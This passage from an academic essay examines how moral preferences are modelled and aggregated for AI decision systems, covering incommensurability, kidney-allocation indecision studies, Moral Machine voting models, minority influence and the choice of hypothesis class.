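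This argument's step from values to options needs more support. A person could have no exchange rate between liberty and equality and still rank every pair of policies, for instance by always putting liberty first. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, observes that philosophers use "incommensurable" for several loosely related ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes two relevant senses. In one, we can say which of two options is better but not by how much. This is a problem for methods that use the size of the difference between scores, such as the Bradley–Terry model, but not for a score that only ranks. In the stronger sense, neither option is better and they are not equally good, a relation no single score can represent.

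The small-improvement argument is the main argument that the stronger kind exists. In Joseph Raz's example, a person chooses between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist.

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career, perhaps with a higher salary, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is not better than the musical one.
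4. If the original careers were equally good, the improved legal career would be better than the musical one.
5. So the original careers are not equally good.

The main reply is that "better than" is vague. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle whether they are bald. John Broome and others think that hard comparisons are similar, in that one of the three relations (better, worse or equally good) holds but it is indeterminate which. The first and third steps would then be indeterminate rather than true. Gustafsson (2013) argues that this possibility is enough to defeat the argument. Broome goes further and claims that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. His claim depends on a disputed principle, to which Gustafsson offers a counterexample. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also casts doubt on Broome's argument.

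Others agree that neither career is better and that the two are not equally good, but deny that they are incomparable. Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo were creative in such different ways that it seems wrong to call either more creative or to call them exactly equal. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. She argues that no small improvement could make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, so Michelangelo must be comparable with him too.

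These disagreements matter less for model fitting than one might expect, because vagueness and incomparability both suggest replacing the single score with a set of acceptable scores. Suppose one dependent could reasonably be worth anything from two to six life years. A patient with one dependent who would gain three fewer years than a rival with none is then ahead on scores that value a dependent at more than three years and behind on scores that value one at less. Giving that patient another month of life improves their position on every score without settling the comparison, which is the pattern the small-improvement argument requires. If people are instead ignorant of the right ranking, a single score with a wide margin of error is a better model, because more information could narrow the margin.

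Forcing people to choose makes these possibilities hard to tell apart. Benavoli and colleagues describe someone who judges options by two scores and, when forced to choose, combines them with a weight that varies slightly each time. The chance that this person chooses x over z is approximately

Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) )

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are x's leads on the two scores, t is the average weight on the first, and τ measures how much that weight varies. Suppose t is 0.5 and τ is 0.1. Option A scores 6 and 4, option B scores 4 and 6, and A+, a slight improvement on A, scores 6.1 and 4.

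| Comparison | Lead in the average score | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0 | 50% |
| A+ against A | 0.05 | Almost 100% |
| A+ against B | 0.05 | 55% |

The Bradley–Terry model must give the last two comparisons the same probability because the gap is the same. It would therefore wrongly describe this person as making random mistakes, although they never choose an option that is worse on both scores. Researchers could look for this pattern using forced choices alone. Finding it would show that hesitation depends on more than the gap, but a single score could still explain the pattern if its noise varied from pair to pair.

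### What people do when they may decline to choose

A more direct approach is to let people decline to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and let some of them answer "flip a coin". In the first study, 62 people with this option and 60 without it answered the same 15 questions.

| Group | How the coin flips count | Share for the more popular patient |
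|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | No flips allowed | 83% |
| Could flip | Discarded | 89% |
| Could flip | Half a vote for each patient | 77% |

Counting each coin flip as half a vote did not reproduce the forced choices, as it should have if people flipped only when they had no preference. By a rough calculation, people who would have flipped a coin choose the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time when they have to choose. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that indecision is not limited to equivalent options. The result rules out exact ties as the only explanation, but people could still be flipping coins over near-ties, where they lean one way but think the difference is too small to decide who gets a kidney.

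The second study compared several explanations. Each person judged 40 pairs of patients described by age, drinking and dependents. After removing those who never flipped a coin, McElfresh and colleagues fitted models to 106 people, using half of each person's answers for training and half for testing. In the simplest indecision model, the chance of flipping a coin depends on the gap d between the two patients' scores and on a threshold λ:

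P(flip) = e^λ / (e^λ + e^d + e^(−d))

When λ is 1, the person flips a coin 58 per cent of the time if the scores are equal and 12 per cent of the time if they differ by 3 points. The other indecision models assume different reasons for declining to choose.

| The person tends to flip a coin when | People this model fitted best |
|---|---|
| The two scores are close | 29 |
| Both patients have high scores | 22 |
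| The two scores are far apart | 11 |
| Both patients have low scores | 8 |
| Neither patient is sufficiently ahead on every feature | 0 |

A small neural network was best for 30 people, a standard logistic model for five and random guessing for one. The differences in fit were modest. The first two models in the table gave a person's actual answer a median probability of about 43 or 44 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the logistic model and 33 per cent for guessing. The neural network's median was slightly worse than guessing because it had nearly memorised the 20 training answers.

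The last model in the table comes closest to representing incomparability, and it was not the best model for anyone. This is evidence against a very strict form of incomparability, in which even a large lead on one feature cannot make up for falling behind on another. The other four models all use a single linear score for each person and add a reason for declining to choose, so refusing to choose is not by itself evidence that someone lacks a score.

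A threshold also solves the problem with ties. Suppose someone flips a coin whenever two scores differ by less than 1 point, and three patients score 0, 0.6 and 1.2. The first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third is chosen over the first. However, a threshold cannot explain the small-improvement argument, because a slightly improved option is as close to its original as to the rival, so if it ties with the rival it also ties with the original.

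In one comparison, two patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but when they could flip a coin, most did so. Someone who compared the patients on several scores, with no threshold for how large a difference must be to count, would always choose the lighter drinker, who does at least as well on every score. Participants may have thought the difference too small to matter, or that one drink should not decide who lives. A model trained on the forced answers would capture neither possibility and would give the kidney to the lighter drinker every time. Offering a system the option to flip a coin is not enough if it never uses it, and most of the language models in *Who Gets the Kidney?* did not use it before fine-tuning.

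### Can any moral theory become a ranking?

One defence of single scores is that absolute rules can be rewritten as rankings of outcomes, if the outcomes are described in enough detail. Philosophers call this consequentializing. Suppose a surgeon refuses to remove one person's kidney without consent, even to stop two other surgeons from each doing the same. The surgeon can't just be minimising the number of such operations, because operating would reduce that number from two to one. But if the descriptions record who operates, the surgeon can rank "I remove one" below "others remove two" and choose the higher-ranked outcome. Each surgeon who follows this rule then needs a different ranking.

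If a description may include the choice itself, some ranking will fit any behaviour, but it will predict nothing about the next case. Redescribing features to rescue additivity has the same problem. Some theories are also hard to rewrite as rankings. If every option in a tragic dilemma is wrong, a ranking still puts at least one of them at the top. And a ranking of two patients doesn't show whether choosing the lower one would be wrong or merely second best. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) explain in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that right and wrong, unlike good and bad, do not come in degrees.

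Another objection is that the rewriting loses a theory's reasons. In an example from Knoks and Slavkovik, one person gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying, and another does so to look good. Both perform the same act, but only the first responds to what matters. A ranking of outcomes can fit both people's choices. Knoks and Slavkovik also say that a system trained to maximise a reward can justify its choices only with the uninformative claim that "it maximized the reward".

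The reasons behind a verdict matter even to a hospital that only wants to predict verdicts, because they affect what happens in new cases. One surgeon might refuse to operate without consent because of the patient's rights, and another because the law forbids it. They would agree on every case until the law changed, and a score fitted to their past choices could not predict which of them would then change their mind. A score with named features preserves some of this information, since it shows whether the weight fell on consent or legality.

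### Keeping more than one number

The main alternative is to keep several scores for each option and decide how to combine them. For example, three patients might each have one score for need and another for benefit.

| Patient | Need | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 3 |
| Q | 7 | 9 |
| R | 6 | 8 |

Adding the scores selects Q, and putting need first selects P. A third rule ranks one patient above another only when the first is ahead on both scores. Under this rule, Q dominates R, who is behind on both, so R is ruled out. The rule doesn't rank P and Q against each other, so the preference is incomplete.

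Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a separate reward for each value and then a set of weights for each person. This makes it easier to see which values drive a decision, but the weighted sum is still a single score. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that such sums let a high enough score for usefulness offset a severe violation, and that they can miss balanced options. If three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), no weights make the third one best, although neither of the others dominates it. This second objection applies to adding and not to single scores in general, because multiplying the two numbers also gives a single score and would select the balanced option.

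Learning incomplete preferences requires data in which respondents can say that they cannot rank two options. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, a learner recovered two hidden scores from 100 choices in which the simulated person could keep both options. In a similar example with one score, 30 pairwise comparisons were enough to recover the ranking. The two examples are not a controlled comparison, and neither simulated person made mistakes, but learning two scores probably takes more answers than learning one. Real answers are also harder to interpret, because people decline to choose for several reasons.

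Incomplete preferences also leave more choices unsettled. If an option's scores vary independently, the number of choices that dominance can settle falls quickly as scores are added.

| Number of scores | Pairs in which one option dominates | Options out of 100 that no other dominates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | About 5 |
| 3 | 25% | About 14 |
| 6 | 3% | About 59 |

Spizzirri argues that a system choosing among the remaining options must use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a human, and that none of these is a good solution. This is too pessimistic about arbitrary choice. If it is permissible to prefer either of two patients, a lottery between them does not go against anyone's values and may be the fairest method. Repeated arbitrary choices are riskier. Suppose A+ is better than A, and B is incomparable to both. A system that switches from A+ to B, and then from B to A, ends up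 with a worse option than it started with. To avoid this, it would have to keep track of its earlier choices.

Benavoli and colleagues argue for asking a human. In their model, a robot can act, do nothing or defer to a person who may stop it. A robot that is certain of the person's scores and mistakes forced choices between incomparable options for errors never finds deferring best. If the person is rational and can call options incomparable, deferring is never a dominated choice. If the person makes mistakes, whether deferring is dominated depends on the case. They expect a robot that has to learn several scores to defer more often, so using this remedy in a hospital would take more staff time.

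Ordered constraints are much more decisive. *SPA* (2025) applies them to language models by putting harmlessness first and helpfulness second. In the mathematical formulation, no gain in helpfulness can justify a loss of harmlessness. But the method only approximates this ordering by building pairs of responses and fine-tuning on them with DPO or a similar method. The trained model is therefore not guaranteed to follow it. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building the priority of a shutdown instruction into the system and learning only the value of the tasks from data. This avoids inferring an absolute priority from finitely many answers, but the designers must choose the order.

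Even when the order is known, a system may have to measure how well each option does on each value. Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier* that neither dominance nor lexical priority always needs fewer measurements. If two options differ by the same amount on each of four values and each option is ahead on two, lexical priority needs about twice as many noisy measurements as dominance. If one option is ahead by 1 on every value except the last, where it is ahead by only 0.1, dominance needs about 100 times as many as lexical priority. These figures do not include the work of finding out which order people endorse.

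A strict order can also give too much weight to small differences. If waiting time comes first and the hospital records it in days, life years matter only between patients who joined the list on the same day. The hospital could instead group waiting times into two-year bands and compare life years within each band. This rule produces no cycles, and a single score can represent it if life years are recorded to limited precision and outcomes are certain. But two patients who joined the list one day apart could fall into different bands, and the one who joined first would then have priority however few life years they stood to gain.

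## What happens when many people's models are combined?

A hospital or a carmaker needs one decision even when the people it consults disagree. Aggregation combines many people's preferences or fitted models into that decision. Unlike modeling a single person, it requires someone to decide how much each person counts and what a minority can expect. The choice of hypothesis class can settle some of these questions before anyone has discussed them.

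### A vote among 1.3 million models

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and each choice kills a different group of people or animals. Visitors judge 13 dilemmas per session, picking the outcome they prefer in each. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and finds three clusters of countries with different preferences. According to Vice, people overall preferred to save humans over animals, the young over the old, and more people over fewer. The respondents chose to visit the website, so they do not represent the public of any country.

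The neural network described earlier used these data to predict a typical respondent. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a system that could decide new dilemmas on the respondents' behalf, and built it in four steps:

1. Collect comparisons. They used 18,254,285 from 1,303,778 people.
2. Fit a linear Thurstone–Mosteller model, with 23 weights, to each person's answers.
3. Average everyone's weights to get a single summary model.
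4. When a dilemma arises, use the summary model to predict how people would rank the options, and apply a voting rule to those rankings.

The third step saves time, since a car with failed brakes cannot run a million models before it has to act. To check how closely the summary model matches the individual models, Noothigattu and colleagues compared its choice with the winner of a vote among them. They used the Borda count, in which an option gets one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten.

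These figures show that the summary accurately represents the fitted models, but not whether those models accurately represent the people, because both sides of the comparison use the fitted models. There is reason to doubt the models' accuracy, since each person gave only about 14 answers. In the simulation described earlier, using 20 features instead of ten lowered the share of correct group decisions to 74.6 per cent with 30 answers per person and to 88.2 per cent with 100.

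Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel when the system combines many people. That is reasonable for random errors, but averaging won't remove errors that many people share, for instance if many respondents use thresholds that no linear model can represent. Asking each person more questions can at least fix the shortage of answers. In the food donation project in Pittsburgh, many participants answered as many as 100 comparisons, and their models predicted roughly 90 per cent of answers.

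### Why the choice of voting rule stopped mattering

Voting rules are controversial because different rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Suppose a hundred people fall into three camps, and there are three options scored on two features. Option a scores 4 and 0, option b scores 3 and 3, and option c scores 0 and 4.

| Camp | Weights | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
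| 40 people | 10 and 1 | 40 | 33 | 4 |
| 35 people | 1 and 10 | 4 | 33 | 40 |
| 25 people | 5 and 10 | 20 | 45 | 40 |
| Average of all 100 | 5.6 and 6.4 | 22.4 | 36.0 | 25.6 |

The plurality rule, which counts only first choices, picks a. The Borda count picks b, with 125 points against 95 for c and 80 for a. It is an ethical question whether the largest group's first choice should beat a compromise that nobody ranks last.

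In the system built by Noothigattu and colleagues, this question never arises. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns voting rules that are anonymous (they treat all voters alike), neutral (they treat all options alike) and monotonic (moving an option up in someone's ranking never hurts it or helps a losing rival). When the rankings come from a Thurstone–Mosteller model, every such rule accepts the option with the highest score as a winner, or at least as tied for first place. The proof is short:

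1. The model adds the same amount of random variation to every option's score. If a has at least as high a score as b, then any ranking with a above b is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two exchanged.
2. Suppose a rule picks b and rejects a. Wherever a ranking with a above b is more probable than its counterpart, move the excess probability to the counterpart. This only moves b up and a down, so b still wins and a still loses.
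3. The result is the original set of rankings with a and b exchanged. By neutrality, a must now win, which contradicts the second step.

The theorem is correct, but it applies to rankings that the summary model generates. In the example, the average weights put b first by more than ten points, so almost every ranking drawn from the summary model has b at the top, and plurality picks b as well. Only 25 of the actual people had b as their first choice. The summary model also belongs to a hypothesis class, which contains only societies where everybody shares a single ranking and departs from it at random, so it cannot represent real camps with different values. The voting rules agree because this class excludes the disagreements that would make them pick different winners, so their agreement does not show that they are ethically equivalent.

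Removing losing options can change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose half of a group ranks five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half ranks them y, w, x, u, v. The Borda count picks x, but if u and v become unavailable, it picks y. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that such reversals can't happen when the Borda count is applied to a Thurstone–Mosteller model, which is useful for a self-driving car because it faces a different set of options each time.

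*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extends the theorem to two other definitions of when one option is better than another. Under one of them, an option is better if a majority prefers it. When preferences are unrestricted, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and well-known rules such as Kemeny's and Dodgson's sometimes select an option while rejecting another that a majority likes at least as much. With suitable models of the population, many rules avoid this and pick the same option. Fioravanti and colleagues suggest that a designer could then justify a system's decisions by citing the attractive properties of all these rules. This justification depends on how accurate the model is, because the properties apply to votes the model predicts rather than votes people cast.

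### How an average can overrule a majority

Averaging also makes the size of each person's weights matter. Suppose three people compare options A and B, where A is better by 1 on the first feature and worse by 1 on the second.

| Person | Weights | Lead of the option |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 0 | +1 |
| Second | 1 and 0 | +1 |
| Third | 0 and 5 | −5 |
| Average | 0.67 and 1.67 | −1 |

Two of the three favour the option, but the average rejects it.

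A utilitarian might accept this result because the third person cares five times as much. A well-known argument for adding people's scores in this way rests on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955, which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites. Roughly, if society's preferences about risky prospects obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's score must be a weighted sum of the individuals' scores. When those scores are linear, the sum is also linear, and its weights are a weighted average of the individuals' weights. But the theorem doesn't determine how much each person's score should count, and the result in the example depends on that.

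Pairwise choices do not reveal it either, because large fitted weights can simply mean that someone answers consistently, as the kidney example showed. Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the first two people choose the option 84 per cent of the time, and the third rejects it almost every time. The third person may have stronger convictions, or may follow a simple rule while the other two hesitate because they take both features seriously and find the dilemma hard. The fitted weights would be the same in both cases, and the hesitant people would count for less.

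Even a person's consistency is hard to measure from 14 answers when the model has 23 weights. Some set of weights can usually reproduce all 14 answers, whatever they are, so the answers don't limit how large the weights grow. Their size, and therefore the person's influence on the average, depends on a penalty on large weights or on when the software stops searching.

One remedy is to rescale everyone's weights to the same length before averaging. The third person's weights become 0 and 1, the average becomes 0.67 and 0.33, and the option wins. Consistent people no longer get extra influence, but rescaling also discards any real difference in how much people care. The result also depends on the units, because recording ages in decades instead of years changes the length of a list of weights. Letting the individual models vote on each dilemma avoids the problem of scale, since a vote uses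 only the direction of a preference, but voting takes longer and, as discussed below, can leave a minority with no influence on the outcome.

### Borrowing answers from a group

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, approach the shortage of answers differently. They assume that the members of a group have related values. A person's weights w are drawn from a normal distribution around the group's average:

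w ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

Σ records how much members' weights on each feature differ and which weights tend to vary together. Someone who strongly values saving infants probably also strongly values saving pregnant women, so an answer about one is evidence about the other. The model learns each person's weights, the group's average weights and Σ at the same time.

For example, suppose a group's average weight on saving children is 1, and members' weights have a variance of 1. One member's own answers suggest a weight of 3, but with an error variance of 4 because there are so few of them. The model gives each figure an influence inversely proportional to its variance:

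(3/4 + 1/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = 1.4

If further answers reduced the error variance to 0.25, the estimate would rise to 2.6. A person's estimate therefore starts close to the group's and moves toward what their own answers indicate as they give more of them. The pull toward the group also keeps anyone's weights from growing without limit.

Kim and colleagues tested the model on samples of 4 to 128 people drawn from 10,000 Moral Machine respondents. They fitted it to each person's first eight judgments and predicted the remaining five. Accuracy rose as the sample grew, but not for a version that treated each person separately. This is evidence that other respondents' judgments help predict an individual's, but because the researchers treated each sample as one group, it doesn't show that a particular country or culture shares a moral norm.

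Borrowing can also misrepresent people with unusual views. A normal distribution has one peak, so it describes a group with two opposed camps poorly. If half the members give a feature a weight of 2 and half give it −2, the average is 0, a weight that no member holds. The variance between members is then 4, and a person whose answers suggest a weight of 2, with an error variance of 4, gets an estimate of 1. Both camps therefore appear more moderate than they are. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising a population with several models instead of one, which could keep the camps separate, but they leave open how to find and combine those models.

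### Eight weights for kidney patients

When there are few enough types of case, a single model doesn't need linear scores. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked the public which patients should have priority in a kidney exchange. They first asked 100 people which attributes a kidney allocation policy should consider and which it should ignore. Age was named 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the instructions had given it as an example. Behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, came second and general health third. The researchers dropped everything else, including dependents, which 18 responses had supported considering.

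They then gave each of the three attributes two values. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and either had skin cancer in remission or were otherwise healthy. This made eight types of patient and 28 pairs, and 289 people judged every pair. Young, healthy, light drinkers won 94.0 per cent of their comparisons. Old, healthy, light drinkers won 56.1 per cent, and young, heavy drinkers with cancer won 43.5 per cent.

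The fitted model gives each type its own weight, so it assumes nothing about how age, drinking and cancer combine. When two types are compared, the chance that a random respondent prefers each one is proportional to its weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model on another scale. Although there is no explicit vote, the weights rank the eight types by the share of comparisons each won, as a Borda count would, because everyone judged every pair.

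The exchange uses the weights only to break ties. It always chooses a plan with the largest possible number of transplants, even if a smaller plan includes patients with higher weights. When several plans reach that number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total weight.

Noothigattu and colleagues object that these weights measure the wrong thing. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 per cent of the time, the young patient's weight is nine times as high, but that doesn't mean saving the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. The objection matters when the exchange compares groups of patients. Suppose three types of patient have weights of 9, 4 and 1.

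| Plan | Total weight | Total of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| One patient with weight 9, one with weight 1 | 10 | 2.2 |
| Two patients with weight 4 | 8 | 2.8 |

The logarithm of a weight is the patient's Bradley–Terry score, so both columns come from the same fitted model and predict the same answers, but they lead to different plans. The 28 comparisons don't determine which numbers to add, because nobody compared one pair of patients with another.

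Freedman and colleagues found in simulations that the exact weights made little difference beyond the order they implied, so in practice the objection may rarely change who gets a kidney. But using weights at all substantially helped or hurt patients whose blood types make them hard to match, depending on the weight they were given.

### What a minority can expect

Even if averaging gives everyone the same influence, a minority may get less than its share of the decisions. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a population of two groups, with all members of a group sharing the same linear weights. All the weight vectors have the same magnitude, so nobody gains influence by being more consistent. The paper measures how often the averaged weights produce the minority's preferred choice when the groups disagree.

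The answer depends on how far apart the groups are. Think of each group's weights as an arrow. If the arrows point the same way, the groups agree about everything, and if they point in opposite directions, they agree about nothing. Let φ be the angle between them and α the minority's share of the population. The average is an arrow between the two, at an angle δ from the majority's, where

tan δ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

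If the cases vary equally in every direction, the minority wins a share δ/φ of the disputes.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Won by a minority of 10% | Won by a minority of 30% | Won by a minority of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 9% | 28% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 7% | 26% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| 150° | 83% | 2% | 13% | 26% |

The minority always gets less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. When the groups are far apart, much of the minority's influence cancels part of the majority's arrow, which shortens the average without turning it much. Still, this minority does better under averaging than under a majority vote on each case, because it would lose every vote.

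The minority does worse if people report their weights strategically. Suppose the minority makes up 30 per cent and cares only about the second feature, while the majority cares only about the first. If the minority honestly reports (0, 1) and the majority honestly reports (1, 0), the average weighted by group size is (0.7, 0.3). If the majority instead reports (0.90, −0.43), pretending to dislike what the minority values, the average is (0.63, 0) and the majority wins every dispute. The minority cannot do better by changing its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority always wins under any pair of reports that neither group can gain by changing alone. No such pair exists if the groups are nearly opposed and close in size.

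Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to answer strategically, because their answers would not control any real cars. The staff of a hospital or a food charity might have more reason to do so. The theorem also assumes that everyone's weight vector has the same length, which the original system did not require. In that system, a minority that answered very consistently could gain influence, so it might do better than Feffer and colleagues predict.

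They consider two alternatives, taking the median of each weight and following the preferences of one person picked at random. The median is harder to manipulate, but with two uniform groups it equals the majority's weight, so the minority has no influence. Picking a person at random gives a minority of 30 per cent its way 30 per cent of the time on average, and nobody gains by lying. The usual objection to random selection is that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked.

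### Sharing out the decisions

A system that makes many decisions can give minorities their share of the decisions without a lottery. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies rules under which 30 per cent of voters, if they always agree with each other, should approve of at least about 30 per cent of the decisions.

One of these rules, Proportional Approval Voting, gives each voter one point for the first decision they approve of, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third and so on. It then picks the series of decisions with the most points. Suppose 70 people disagree with 30 others about ten decisions. Giving the minority a third decision adds 30 × 1/3, or 10 points, and takes away the majority's eighth, which is worth 70 × 1/8, or 8.75. Giving the minority a fourth would add 7.5 points and lose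 10, so it gets three of the ten. This rule requires all ten decisions to be known in advance, which isn't possible for a car. Another rule, Sequential Phragmén, can be applied to each case as it comes, but has somewhat weaker guarantees.

Chandak and colleagues tried such rules on the Moral Machine data. They fitted one model to each of 197 countries and had the models vote on 100 dilemmas with 100 options each. For comparison, they trained a combined model on 100 answers from every country. The combined model chose the same option as a simple vote in 84 per cent of dilemmas, so pooling the answers did little to blend the countries' views. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly across countries and raised it among the least satisfied quarter.

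Chandak and colleagues used dilemmas that were not typical. They picked options on which countries disagreed, because the models had very similar preferences about randomly chosen options. Each country also had one model and one vote, so the proportional rules protected small countries but not minorities within a country.

Proportionality is easier to defend for a food charity's deliveries than for car crashes. If the charity makes hundreds of deliveries a year, it seems fair that a minority of its volunteers should sometimes get the outcome they favour. It's harder to justify a death in a crash to the victim's family by saying it was the minority's turn to decide. One advantage of averaging is that it treats similar cases alike, whereas proportionality could make two nearly identical crashes end differently only because of the order in which they happened.

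### When everyone agrees

If everyone prefers one case to another, almost every standard voting rule ranks the preferred case higher. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that Bradley–Terry fitting, the usual method, can rank it lower. Their result applies to systems that fit one linear score to everybody's comparisons at once, as a reward model with fixed features does.

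In a small example, sixty people give both features a weight of 1, and forty others give the first feature a weight of −1 and the second a weight of 1. Everyone answers three questions.

| Question | Lead of the first option on feature 1 | Lead on feature 2 | People who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

The best-fitting linear score gives the first feature a weight of about 0.006 and the second a weight of about −0.004. The second weight is negative even though all 100 people think that feature counts in an option's favour. In the second question, the first option has twice the lead on feature 1 that it had in the first question, but no more people choose it. If everyone shared one noisy rule, this could only be because feature 2 lowers that option's score. The answers to the third question contradict this, but its two options are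 so alike that those answers have little effect on the weights.

The fit also goes against a majority here, since the weights of the 60 would match the majority's choice on all three questions. Ge and colleagues prove that such failures are possible for a broad family of fitting methods, including the common ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes their proof, in which two camps rank six options in nearly opposite orders and agree about only one pair. These are constructed cases, and the theorem does not show how often real data would cause the problem.

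The linear class causes the failure of unanimity. A Bradley–Terry model that gives every case its own number respects unanimous preferences as long as all pairs come up equally often, so the eight kidney weights could not fail in this way. Fitting each person separately and then averaging also avoids the problem, because if everyone's weights favour one case over another, so does their average, however large or small each person's weights are. In the example, averaging the two groups' weights gives 0.2 and 1, which matches all three majorities. But averaging can still overrule a majority when people disagree, as it did with the three people earlier.

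Relying on majorities alone does not solve this. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that returns a linear score and uses only the majority preference between each pair of options will sometimes override a unanimous preference. Their own rule avoids this. Roughly, it allows only rankings that a linear score can produce and that respect every unanimous preference, and among these it picks the one that places the options with the most head-to-head wins nearest the top. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies the more realistic case where each person has compared only some of the pairs.

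Restricting the output to linear scores can rule out a sensible collective ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives an example with three responses in which a linear score can produce only two of the six possible rankings. This happens, for instance, when one response lies exactly between the other two on every feature. A linear score can never put that response first, even if it is the compromise most people would accept. The paper's solution is to let the scores depart slightly from linearity, which widens the hypothesis class and makes more rankings possible.

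## Who should choose the hypothesis class, and by what standard?

Engineers usually choose the hypothesis class, usually for accuracy or convenience. But the choice can also settle moral questions. Suppose a respondent takes 2 points off a patient's score for a serious criminal record. The designers think a hospital should ignore criminal records, so they leave them out of the model, although respondents saw them in the questionnaire. The model then gives past crimes no weight, whatever the respondent thinks.

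The respondent's view can still affect the ranking, in a distorted form. If 40 per cent of heavy drinkers in the questionnaire have a criminal record, compared with 10 per cent of other patients, the respondent takes an average of 0.8 points off heavy drinkers and 0.2 off everyone else. A model that includes drinking but not crime will take about 0.6 points off every heavy drinker, including those who have never broken the law. The designers can avoid this by keeping criminal records in the model while they fit it, then ignoring that weight when the system ranks patients. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) similarly argue in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* that a system needs data on race and religion to detect and correct bias that enters through related features, such as postal codes.

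Restricting the sign of a weight can also rule out a moral view. Designers might require that dependents never count against a patient, which stops the software from drawing odd conclusions from a few careless answers. But some people may think patients without children deserve priority because they have nobody to look after them. If 80 people give each dependent 0.3 points and 20 give each one −0.3, the average weight is 0.18. Under the restriction, the software assigns the 20 dissenters a weight of zero, as if they had no opinion about dependents, and the average rises to 0.24.

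Some choices of hypothesis class have no moral content, such as choosing between two curves that rank every patient identically. But when the choice changes who gets a kidney, the designers need a standard they can defend to the patients.

### Four standards

Predictive accuracy is the easiest standard to check, but it compares the model only with what people said. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of annotators who rate how harmful a text is. If most of them fail to notice antisemitic tropes, a model that predicts their ratings well will miss the tropes too. Accuracy also gives little guidance when hypothesis classes predict about equally well, as the two-stage and logistic models did on the kidney data.

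A second standard is fidelity to how people reason. A neural network may predict the effects of someone's threshold for dependents but fail this standard because, as Cousins and colleagues point out, it replaces the threshold with a process that nobody can interpret. Fidelity should help with unfamiliar cases, such as the patient with eight dependents whom the linear score ranked too high. But a faithful model also copies bad reasoning, which a hospital would not want. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose a recipient. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some of his patients more than others.

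A standard of moral admissibility excludes some considerations even if people endorse them. In preliminary surveys by Sinnott-Armstrong's team, the vast majority of participants agreed that race, gender, religion, political beliefs and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney. Almost all thought that urgency, waiting time and the chance of a successful transplant should affect the decision. They disagreed about mental health, criminal records and dependents, two of which appear in the kidney questionnaires described earlier. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that no survey can show which features ought to count. Even if most respondents had accepted race as a criterion, a hospital should have refused to use it. The standard therefore needs support from outside the data, such as anti-discrimination law or an argument about equal treatment. Otherwise, designers could call any opinion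 they disliked inadmissible.

The last standard is whether people can inspect and challenge the model. A patient who loses a kidney to someone else has a strong claim to know why, and to dispute the reason. Linear models make this easy. Their explanations may not match how anyone thinks, but even a wrong model is more useful if people can read it, because a respondent who sees that the third dependent adds 0.3 points can object that it should add nothing. With a neural network, people can change one fact about a patient and see whether the result changes, but they have to guess which facts to try.

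Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, propose minimum conditions that apply whatever moral view a system is supposed to follow:

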